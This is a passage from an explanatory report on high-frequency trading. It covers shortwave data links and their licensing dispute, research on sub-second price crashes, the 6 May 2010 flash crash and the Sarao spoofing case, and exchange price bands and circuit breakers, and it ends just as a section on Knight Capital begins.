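The members were already transmitting, and the petition lists eight experimental licences held by their affiliates, some of which had operated for seven years. Optiver's affiliate had built a 10 kW transmitter that staff control from several hundred miles away. Its software detects changes in one market, encodes them and ranks them for sending according to settings people have chosen. Tower's system changes frequency automatically when another signal appears.

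Holders of experimental licences may not charge for a service, and the FCC does not intend such licences for regular business. It is hard to tell from outside whether a firm is keeping to these limits. Experimental Radio News' *High-power shortwave trading* reports that 10Band, the Jump and Virtu affiliate, completed a "market trial" in which it delivered financial data to outside participants. The FCC has authorised its station for up to 385 kW of effective radiated power, which takes into account how the antenna focuses the signal. Skywave, a competitor, complains that coalition members use experimental licences for "production purposes", which presumably means everyday trading. The coalition's consultants told the FCC in December 2025 that members had found the shortwave band the most efficient way to send market information "to inform decisions on trades".

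### The objections

The FCC received about 900 comments, many of them from radio amateurs who opposed the plan. Their national association, ARRL (2023), called the petition "seriously flawed" and said that the new signals would certainly disrupt neighbouring amateur bands. It compared the proposed power of 20 kW with a current limit of 1 kW. The coalition replies that the 1 kW limit applies to voice and that the rules set no limit for other kinds of signal.

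The two sides disagreed most sharply about how far a signal may spill outside its own channel. The coalition's engineering study simulated 1,440 combinations of beam direction, frequency, season, time of day and sunspot activity. It concluded that users of neighbouring frequencies would be safe if transmitters weakened their spillover by at least 35 decibels, a factor of about 3,200. But the coalition's proposed rule requires less than that close to the channel. For a 50 kHz signal, it requires no weakening at the channel's edge, 25 decibels at 25 kHz beyond the edge, and 35 decibels only at about 47 kHz beyond it. The amateurs' main band at 14 MHz is 350 kHz wide, so a station right beside it could leave more than an eighth of the band with less protection than the study assumed. The amateurs were right about what the rule would permit, though a well-built transmitter may spill much less.

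The study accepted that users of the same frequency could experience interference at some times and places, and relied on stations to leave the frequency when needed. Most of the members' systems listen before they transmit. But a transmitter in Illinois can't always detect a weak signal that someone in another region is trying to receive, so a channel that seems empty may be in use. Tower tries to reduce this problem by collecting data from public receivers elsewhere.

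Government users objected too. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages federal agencies' use of radio, raised their concerns with the FCC that August (NTIA, 2023). *Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* lists the Air Force, the Navy and the Coast Guard among the bodies involved. The Coast Guard worries that more transmitters will raise the background noise across the whole band, according to Radio World's *Financial Traders Seek Permanency for Shortwave Data*. The coalition replied that few firms want these licences and that years of experiments had produced no formal complaints.

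The lack of complaints is weak evidence that these stations caused no interference. The FCC had excused several of them from identifying themselves on the air, so a listener could not easily tell who was causing interference. In December 2025 the FCC withdrew the exemptions and threatened to cancel the licences of stations that did not comply. Experimental Radio News' *HF trading lobby presses on* reports that the FCC was responding to interference complaints from the band's existing users, although it is not clear who complained or about which stations.

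The coalition's consultants met FCC staff on 5 December 2025 and argued that permanent inaction amounts to a denial. The petition was still pending in January 2026, and the FCC appears not to have ruled on it by early December 2026, which leaves the firms on temporary but renewable licences.

### Broadcasters suspected of serving traders

Three other companies applied instead to run international broadcasting stations. Langan (2025), in *Mystery Surrounds Three Pending U.S. Shortwave Stations*, reported that in January 2025 the FCC gave construction permits to DPA Mac and Parable Broadcasting and a full licence to Turms Tech. DPA Mac and Parable had also wanted to send data from point to point, which they called "datacasting". The FCC refused to allow this, reasoning that the public abroad could not receive and enjoy encoded data as a broadcast.

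The evidence that these stations were meant for trading is circumstantial but fairly strong. DPA Mac and Parable both chose sites within 50 miles of Chicago. Bennett Kobb, who writes Experimental Radio News, pointed out in The SWLing Post's *High-Frequency Trading Service* (2022) that DPA Mac promised a worldwide service but aimed its signals only at places with foreign exchanges. He argued that the company wanted a broadcasting licence because no ordinary licence allowed private international data links on shortwave. Amateur Radio Newsline's *Financial Traders Renew Plea for Use of HF Bands* confuses these stations with the coalition's experimental ones, which operate under different rules.

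### What outsiders can find out

Radio links leave more public traces than trading programs do, because they need licences, land and masts. The researcher Alexandre Laumonier has documented Europe's microwave networks in detail on his blog. One of its contributors, the engineer Bob Van Valzah, noticed new shortwave antennas while cycling around the Chicago suburbs. Planning records show that in 2016 two microwave companies owned by trading firms applied to build 300-metre masts on the Kent coast, to straighten the route from London to Frankfurt. The local council refused in 2017, and the links continued to cross the Channel further south, on a route about 10 µs slower.

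In the United States, anyone can look up the locations and frequencies of experimental stations, but the technical and business details are secret. Skywave requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that the public needed the experiments' results to judge a petition that relied on them. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) rejected the request that December because rivals could exploit the withheld material, which includes test plans, antenna details, business plans and some findings. The FCC considered the coalition's published engineering study sufficient, but that study simulates hypothetical transmitters, so outsiders cannot use it to check what the real ones did.

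The FCC works to prevent interference between radio users and does not examine the trades that a signal sets off. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, oversees some links. In 2020 it decided that wireless connections sold by affiliates of the New York Stock Exchange counted as part of the exchange, so the exchange must file their prices and terms with the SEC. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. The decision does not cover links that trading firms build for themselves, and no US market regulator appears to supervise those as part of the market.

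This gap could mislead an investigator. Suppose a large order reaches a London exchange 25 ms after a price jumps in New York. A signal takes 29.5 ms by cable, so an investigator who knows only about the cable would attribute the order to coincidence or suspect that the trader knew of the jump in advance. But a firm with a shortwave receiver could have learned of the jump by radio. Only the firm's own records could show which explanation is right.

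## Price crashes that begin and end within a second

Trading programs running beside an exchange can react to one another many times before a person reacts once, so a share price can collapse too quickly for anyone to intervene. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to early February 2011 for such events and found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. They reported this in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the preprint of a study they published in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

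Under a test devised by the data company Nanex, a price had to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds to count as an event. Upward spikes counted as well as crashes, and the two were about equally common. In 2009, for example, shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14% in 25 ms, and in 2010 shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26% in 25 ms. The test did not require the price to recover, so some of these events were not flash crashes in the strict sense.

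### The inference from human reaction times

Johnson and colleagues compared the sizes of short and long events. The sizes of large price moves often follow a power law, in which the frequency of a move of size s is proportional to s^(−α) for some constant α. Events lasting more than 1,000 ms fitted a power law closely, but the law no longer fitted well once the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 ms or spikes shorter than about 950 ms.

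They compared these times with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 ms just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and an ordinary person takes about a second to notice something and act on it. They inferred that people and machines set prices together on timescales longer than a second, but that only machines do so on shorter ones. The limit might be shorter for crashes because most investors own shares and respond fastest to a fall. The "transition" in the paper is between longer and shorter events, not a date on which machines took over.

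The inference is weaker than it looks. The long events all lasted between 1,000 and 1,500 ms and were rare. Johnson and colleagues found about ten times as many events lasting 100 to 200 ms as 900 to 1,000 ms. A small sample is easier to fit with a power law, so part of the change may reflect sample size, although they report that it also appears in other statistics. A person can also start a short event by taking a minute to decide on a large order and then pressing a button. The matching engine may then fill the order at ten successive prices in a few milliseconds.

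The data contain prices and trades but no names, so they cannot show whether one firm or many took part in an event, or whether a program or a person sent the first order. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between explanations may require knowing the traders' identities.

### A model of crowding algorithms

The researchers attribute these crashes to fast programs crowding into the same few strategies. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called such a group of programs a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market.

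The model has N traders, who may be people or programs. All of them watch the last m price moves, recorded only as up or down. A strategy specifies what to do after each possible pattern, and each trader has at least two strategies, uses whichever has worked best lately, and stays out if none has done well. There are 2^(m+1) substantially different strategies, so the degree of crowding depends on

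η = 2^(m+1) / N

If η is well below 1, many traders share each strategy and tend to buy or sell together. If it is well above 1, few of them coincide. The paper's formulas give these results for 1,000 traders with two strategies each:

| | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Past price moves watched (m) | 3 | 13 |
| Different strategies | 16 | 16,384 |
| Traders per strategy | About 63 | About 0.06 |
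| Typical price swing, in the model's units | 144 to 204 | 31 |

The swings grow in proportion to the number of traders when the traders have a short memory, but only with the square root of that number when they have a long one. A crash develops when the last three moves were all down and most traders' best strategies respond to that pattern by selling. Their selling pushes the price down again, which leaves the pattern unchanged, so they keep selling until the strategy's recent results no longer favour it. A rebound can follow in the same way after three upward moves.

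Johnson and colleagues link the model to real markets by assuming that m is small, reasoning that a program acting in milliseconds must be simple and use little past information. They did not measure the memory of any real program or how many firms used similar strategies. The model also has no order book, so it cannot reproduce a single large order running through a thin book.

### Orders that sweep through one exchange

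Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute most of these events to such orders. They used Nanex's test and examined 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and May 2010, four of the most volatile months. On average, the price moved 2.45% in 413 ms, over about 19 trades.

Their explanation starts with Rule 611, the US order protection rule, which generally prohibits a trade on one exchange while another displays a better price. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026), the SEC feared that investors would stop displaying good prices if others could bypass them. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange, and it has an exception for intermarket sweep orders. A trader using one may trade immediately at several price levels on a chosen exchange if they also send orders to take the best protected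 prices elsewhere.

Suppose two exchanges have these orders to buy the same share:

| Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|
| 200 shares at $20.00 | 100 shares at $20.00 |
| 200 at $19.95 | 500 at $19.99 |
| 200 at $19.88 | 500 at $19.98 |
| 200 at $19.80 | |

A trader wants to sell 900 shares immediately and will accept $19.80. The trader sends 100 shares to exchange B, enough to fill the buy orders at its best price, and 800 to exchange A as a sweep order. The sweep order fills the buy orders at all four price levels on A, and the price there drops by 1%. The buyers at $19.99 and $19.98 on B buy nothing. The trader receives $17,926, but could have received $17,993 by selling 300 shares at $20.00, 500 at $19.99 and 100 at $19.98. The reported price may jump back at once, because the next seller can go to B and get $19.99. Real events involve more price levels but follow the same pattern.

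A trader might accept lower proceeds to sell faster, because buyers on B could cancel while the trader was selling at the better prices first. On 7 October 2008, 58 trades in Goldman Sachs shares lowered the price by $1.89, or 1.6%, in under 400 ms. The last 57 of those trades carried the sweep-order marker.

Golub and colleagues classed 67.85% of the events as started by sweep orders. In another 4.64%, an exchange routed part of an ordinary order to better prices elsewhere and then filled the rest from its own book. They could not classify the remaining 27.51%. They give the classified share as 71.49% in their text, but the counts in their table, 3,488 and 238 out of 5,140, work out to 72.49%.

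### What the sweep-order markers leave open

Johnson and colleagues argued that a rule designed to restrain falling prices could not have caused the crashes, because upward spikes were just as common. That argument does not apply to Golub and colleagues' explanation, because traders can use sweep orders to buy as well as sell.

The markers are fairly strong evidence that sweep orders were involved. They appeared on 87% of the trades in these events, while research that Golub and colleagues cite put sweep orders at 32% of volume during the crash of 6 May 2010. But a marker does not identify the sender, and several firms may have sent sweep orders one after another. The time stamps are accurate only to 25 ms, which is too coarse to show whether one firm or several were responsible. The fastest traders of that period could respond to a new quote in 2 or 3 ms, so about ten successive reactions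 could fit within 25 ms. Crowding could therefore have produced some of the events that Golub and colleagues attribute to sweep orders, and perhaps some they left unclassified.

They also found that in 38% of events the best displayed price disappeared before anyone traded at it, which suggests that the trader had cancelled the order. They speculated that high-frequency traders caused the crashes, because the events were so fast and because only brokers and clients with special access can send sweep orders.

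The effects of these crashes lasted long enough for people to notice. Golub and colleagues found that the average gap between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges rose from 0.24% in the minute before a crash to 0.58% in the minute after it.

### Thin order books in 2014 and 2021

More recent data suggest that the condition of the order book matters more than either account implied. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr applied the same test to 100 heavily traded US shares and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines had 444 of these on 28 January 2021, when traders who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back. Without those, the 2021 total is still nearly twice the 2014 total. But two years are too few to establish a trend, and 19 of the 100 shares differed between the two years.

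Price jumps tended to be larger when fewer shares had traded, and the gap between buying and selling prices was already widening before an event began. Most events came shortly after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or after it closed at 4 p.m., when few orders are waiting to be filled. Rule 611 applies only between those hours (Laly and Petitjean, 2019, *Mini Flash Crashes*), so its exception for sweep orders cannot explain the events after the close.

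Henrichs and colleagues conclude that cancellations leave gaps in the order book and that an ordinary order then makes the price jump. They think it makes no difference whether people or programs cancel. Their data do not identify traders, so high-frequency firms may have made most of the cancellations. According to Laly and Petitjean's summary of an earlier study, Guhr's group found a large order behind about 60% of events in 2007 and 2008 and suspected that human traders were responsible. But programs send large orders too, and the study's time stamps were accurate only to a second.

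### Studies that identify the traders

*How do participants behave during Flash events?*, a 2018 study by Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined 40 sharp moves in British shares between January 2014 and June 2015, using data that showed which firm had sent each order. Ten of the moves reached their peak or low point in under a second. Large investment banks did most of the trading that drove prices. In the ten fastest events, high-frequency firms cancelled their best-priced orders and replaced them only once the pressure had eased. Across all 40 events, high-frequency firms made an average of £2,200 per event, while the banks lost an average of £633. The researchers could not separate the banks' own trading from their clients'.

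European law has no equivalent of Rule 611, so the British events show that very fast crashes can happen without it. But the British researchers kept only events that affected at least two trading venues, which excluded sweeps confined to one exchange, so the events are not a direct test of Golub and colleagues' account.

*Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examines 148 price drops in 37 Paris shares in 2013. The drops lasted 9.5 minutes on average, so they were slower than the crashes covered in this section, but they show how automated market makers behave under pressure. The market makers had agreed with the exchange to keep offering to buy and sell in return for lower fees. In the 121 drops that hit one share or a few, they bought from the sellers, as intended. In the 27 that formed part of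 wider falls, they sold too, and slower traders bought. All 27 happened on two days, so the second finding rests on little evidence.

The agreements offered no extra reward for staying in a falling market. An earlier version of the paper, *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (2020), estimated that investment banks' market makers lost about €2,800 on average in each isolated drop, and that buying everything the sellers needed to sell would have earned them only about €28.

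That version also reported that high-frequency traders started the crashes and made them worse. The 2025 version reports that investment banks trading for themselves, or clients using the banks' market access, started most of them. The difference is partly due to labels, because the French regulator classes many investment banks as high-frequency traders and the later version no longer applies that label to the banks' clients.

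Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, identified the fastest price shocks by following runs of price changes instead of searching fixed time windows. They found no evidence that high-frequency traders trigger these shocks, but found that these traders trade in the same direction and make the shocks worse. The researchers warn that the results depend on how the events are identified.

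### Controls for crowding and for sweep orders

If crowding causes the crashes, a supervisor could inspect every firm's program and find no fault. The supervisor would need to know how similar the programs are, but firms keep that information secret. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding traders with random strategies, which in their model reduces the swings by a factor of at most √2, or about 1.4. Traders who act against the most popular strategies could reduce the swings about tenfold, but somebody would have to know those strategies and pay for any losses. The researchers had not tried either idea in a real market.

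A sweep order is easier to control, because its sender chooses the worst acceptable price in advance. In the example above, a pre-trade control that barred sales more than 0.5% below the best price would have stopped the order at $19.90, after it had sold 400 shares on exchange A instead of 800. Golub and colleagues wanted regulators to act against firms whose sweep orders cause crashes and to consider banning such orders. They thought protecting every price in every book would be too costly and complex, partly because the orders at those prices might disappear before anyone could reach them.

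The evidence best fits a combination of causes, in which an aggressive order meets a thin order book and fast traders make the book thinner by withdrawing their best prices. Crowding may add to the fall, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause. If so, a limit on each order would be only a partial remedy, because many small orders could each pass the check while buyers cancelled and the price kept falling. An exchange can see this happening on its own book, but only an automatic circuit breaker could respond in time, and its limits would have to be tight enough. None of the 148 drops in Paris triggered the exchange's safeguards. According to Laly and Petitjean, when shares in the US utility Progress Energy fell 90% within a second in September 2010, a five-minute halt gave people time to respond, but only after the fall.

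In June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611. One of its reasons, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), is that the rule has led traders to develop dozens of complicated order types, including sweep orders. An SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027, according to Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026). Without the rule, traders could still run through one exchange's book but would no longer have to take the best prices elsewhere at the same time. Brokers would still have a duty to seek the best result for their clients. The proposal would also delete the definition of an intermarket sweep order, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). If exchanges then stop marking these orders, researchers with only public data will no longer be able to tell which crashes began with one.

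## The crash of 6 May 2010

The sub-second crashes each hit a single share, but on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 almost the whole US share market, along with the futures tied to it, fell and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. At the low point, prices were over 9% below the previous day's close, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated jointly and traced the crash to one firm's automated sale in a nervous market. Researchers and prosecutors have since disputed or added to that account.

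### The sale and the fall

A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. The E-mini is a CME futures contract whose value is $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) noted that the press had identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The company's trading algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

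The timeline follows the regulators' joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and CME's system pauses trading for five seconds |
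| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the fall |

Many individual shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. Falling prices had triggered stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, and few buyers were left. Some shares sold for a cent each against "stub quotes", prices far from the market price that market makers posted to meet their duty to quote, without expecting to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

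The exchanges cancelled those trades, but they chose the 60% cut-off after the crash. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15.90 got the share back, while someone who sold it for $16.10 had to accept the loss. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules banning stub quotes.

### How the program responded to its own effects

A volume target normally restrains a large seller because the program sells more slowly when the market is quiet, but on 6 May it sped up the selling.

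| Contracts traded in the previous minute | Contracts the program sells in the next minute |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 |
| 50,000 | 4,500 |
| 100,000 | 9,000 |

The program tracked trading volume, which can rise without any new buyers. Suppose it sells 100 contracts to firm A, which sells them to B, which sells them to C, which sells them back to A. The volume is now 400 contracts, so the program sells another 36 (9% of 400), although nobody other than these three firms has bought anything.

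A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Let B be the contracts that other business generates each minute, and let k be the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands, including the first sale. Volume then settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09k)

If B is 10,000 and each contract the program sells changes hands once, volume settles at about 11,000 a minute. If each changes hands ten times, volume settles at 100,000 a minute and the program sells 9,000 a minute. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, volume keeps growing. The loop could therefore become powerful only if other traders repeatedly resold the program's contracts.

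According to the regulators' joint report, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect.

The settings made a large difference to the speed of the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues' data show average trading of about 99 contracts a second over the previous three days. Had the market traded at that rate, the program would have needed roughly two hours and twenty minutes, but it finished in about twenty minutes. Within the previous 12 months, according to the joint report, the same firm had taken more than five hours to complete a sale at least as large, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. People had chosen the riskier settings before trading started, and a minimum price would have stopped the program during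 the fall.

### The five-second pause

CME's pause is a circuit breaker for chains of stop orders, in which each sale pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent at the time, the matching engine stops making trades for five seconds. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

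The pause was automatic, and no person could have decided on it in time. At 9,000 contracts a minute, or 150 a second, the program would have used up the remaining buy orders for 1,050 contracts in seven seconds if nobody had replaced them. Prices steadied as soon as the pause ended.

That sequence is good evidence that a rule can interrupt a fall faster than people can. It is weaker evidence that the pause caused the recovery, since nobody knows what would have happened without it, and the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what has happened, so the first buyers to return were probably programs.

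The seller's program kept selling through the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold some 40,000 more in the following minutes, while prices were rising. The recovery evidently depended more on buyers returning than on the selling ending. The seller or its broker could have stopped the program during the roughly 13 minutes before CME's rule took effect. That rule did not apply to shares, so it could not prevent the worst share trades. The circuit breaker for the whole share market required a fall of at least 10%, and the market did not fall that far.

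### What the trading records show about high-frequency firms

Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the buying and selling accounts. From more than 15,000 accounts, they selected those that traded steadily in both directions and held only small positions relative to their volume. They called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour before the crash, so a firm that panicked on 6 May would still be in its original group.

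| | High Frequency Traders | Market Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number active, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest net position as a group | About 4,000 contracts | About 1,500 contracts |
| Link between positions and prices during the fall | No significant change | Changed significantly |
| Shortly before the pause | Sold about 2,000 contracts | Kept the contracts they had bought |

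These firms bought at first, but their combined capacity was tiny compared with a sale of 75,000 contracts. During the fall, long-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Traders outside the two groups bought most of the difference. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs who bought futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the share market.

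High-frequency firms also tended to sell just before the price dropped. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the sales that filled waiting buy orders at the best price. Their share rose to 55% in the last 100 contracts before that price fell, and was 15% afterwards. The pattern was similar on 6 May, and it fits a strategy of trading against slower firms' out-of-date quotes.

The study therefore gives little support to the idea that high-frequency firms caused the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour. Their normal behaviour could still make a crash worse, because a firm that always limits its position will stop buying when it reaches the limit and may then sell into a falling market.

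The records are timed only to the second and contain completed trades, not cancelled orders. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid claims about cause because prices and positions affect each other. Other researchers cannot easily check the work, since the data are confidential and the CFTC reviewed how the authors grouped and presented them.

### The dispute over the seller's role

CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and their final report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. According to Compliance Week, they set out six lines of inquiry in the first report and found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a "fat finger" typing error. The SEC later proposed a single database of orders to speed up such investigations.

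The final report attributed the crash less to a single firm than many headlines suggested. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, stressed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market all day, and buyers were already scarce when the sale began.

Nanex, the data company whose test is used by researchers to find sub-second crashes, disputed the account in October 2010 after examining the seller's trades. It argued that the program only placed offers in the order book and waited for buyers to accept them, and that high-frequency firms did the selling that pushed prices down.

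Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen reached a different result in a 2016 working paper, *The Flash Crash: A cautionary tale about highly fragmented markets*. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the two found that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders. This finding and Nanex's account cannot both be right. But even if Nanex were right, the program could have contributed to the fall, because thousands of waiting sell orders can discourage buyers and absorb demand that would otherwise support the price.

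Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares, may have broken down during the crash. Normally, if the future becomes cheaper than the fund, arbitrageurs buy the future and sell the fund, which brings demand from the share market to the futures market. If they stop, futures sellers can find only the buyers already in the futures market. This need not contradict Kirilenko and colleagues' evidence of arbitrage during the fall, because arbitrageurs could have bought contracts in the early minutes and withdrawn when prices became unreliable.

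### The case against Navinder Sarao

Another explanation appeared in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, when the US authorities announced criminal and civil cases against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

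According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders at least a few price levels above the best selling price. As the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. CME published the ten price levels on either side of the last trade, without names, so other traders could see a large supply of contracts but not that it came from one person. On 6 May the orders were worth around $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the book. The program changed them more than 19,000 times that day.

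The CFTC argued that Sarao had contributed to an imbalance between sell and buy orders that helped cause the crash. This is plausible, since large visible sell orders can drive buyers away. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His orders were also worth about a twentieth of the mutual fund company's sale. He may have made the market more fragile, but the evidence does not show that his orders were necessary for the crash.

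Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. His plea did not establish what caused the crash. The US made spoofing a specific offence in July 2010, two months after the crash, so the spoofing charge had to concern later conduct.

Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected his scheme in their earlier research, because they used trade records and the scheme relied on orders that did not trade. CME had the full set of order messages, but investigators had to know what pattern to look for.

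### Price bands for single shares

In June 2010, US exchanges began pausing trading in some large companies' shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. These pauses began only after the bad trades had happened. Starting in April 2013, the exchanges replaced them with a system called limit up–limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band. The SEC approved the system as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019.

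The LULD Plan sets price limits above and below the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. How far the limits are from that average depends on the share's previous closing price and on whether the share belongs to the group of large companies and heavily traded funds.

| Previous closing price | Large companies and heavily traded funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
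| Over $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Under $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for the first group and for other shares priced at $3 or less.

For a large company whose shares have averaged $40, the band runs from $38 to $42. If the lowest selling price drops to $38, a "limit state" begins. The band immediately blocks trades below $38 but still allows trades at $38. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their offers, trading continues as normal. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes and can extend the pause. The 15 seconds give programs time to respond, and the pause gives people time to respond.

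The one-cent trades of 2010 could not happen under this rule during normal trading hours. But the band moves with the market, so it does not stop a steady decline. A share that falls by 1% every minute stays only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose 45% in an hour without reaching a 5% limit. Many of the sub-second crashes are also too small to reach that limit, since Golub and colleagues found an average move of 2.45%.

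The exchanges say the system has reduced sudden price swings, and in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) they cite studies from the trial period, some by the SEC's own economists. However, extreme trades are rarer partly because the rule forbids them, so the harder test is whether investors get fair prices when trading resumes.

### 24 August 2015

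On the morning of 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after falls in China and elsewhere. The new system paused trading 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these pauses affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like shares. Trading in each affected product therefore paused about three times on average, for a total of at least 15 minutes.

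Some of these funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, as SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps by buying the cheap fund and selling its shares. That morning they often could not tell what the shares were worth. Nearly half of the shares the funds held did not start trading on time at the New York Stock Exchange, where staff opened trading manually, as The TRADE reported. Trading pauses in the funds then prevented arbitrageurs from buying them.

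The late openings do not explain all of the volatility. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq shares opened on schedule. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a jump in trading volume together with a withdrawal of buy and sell orders. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause.

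The bands worked as intended for each security, but the securities depended on one another. A pause that gives people time to value one share can take away information they need to value a fund that holds it. The exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts. Under an amendment the SEC approved in January 2017, other exchanges must wait for a share's main exchange to reopen trading in it, so that one auction sets the price.

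### Later stress and overnight trading

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker halted share trading on four days. By then, its first threshold was a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which triggers a 15-minute halt. On three of those days, the index closed below its level at the halt. A pause can help when buyers have briefly disappeared, but it doesn't stop investors from selling in response to bad news.

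The thresholds for single shares are reached far more often. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) reports 10,763 pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024. Only 11.1% of the 97,195 limit states led to a pause, so most ended within 15 seconds. Smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65% of the pauses. The roughly 1,000 large companies together had less than one pause every two days.

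The committee, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. Its figures measure how often the system intervened, not how much money it saved or cost investors. They are also yearly totals and daily averages, which obscure the most volatile days. On 4 April 2025, for example, the S&P 500 fell about 6% during a trade dispute, just short of the 7% fall that would have halted the whole market.

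Exchanges have prepared to trade shares overnight, when fewer orders are available to absorb a large sale and fewer people are at work to notice a problem. The LULD Plan's members expected this trading to start on 6 December 2026. In August, the SEC approved temporary price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026).

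The night bands are simpler and much wider than the daytime ones, and they stay fixed until morning. They are based on two prices, the day's closing price and the last sale of at least a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $50 and then trades at $54, its overnight range is $40 to $64.80. Reaching a limit does not trigger an automatic five-minute pause. The main exchange can halt the share, but trading in it then stops for the rest of the session. Shares that close at $1 or more also get a band of at least $3 in each direction, so a $5 share could fall to $2 before reaching its limit.

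## Two firms that lost control of their own orders: Knight Capital and Citigroup

Price bands limit how far a share can fall, but they don't prevent a firm from sending unintended orders. Preventing those is mainly the job of the firm's pre-trade controls and the people watching its systems. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of European shares entered a sale of $444 billion. The bank sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest.

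### How Knight reactivated old code

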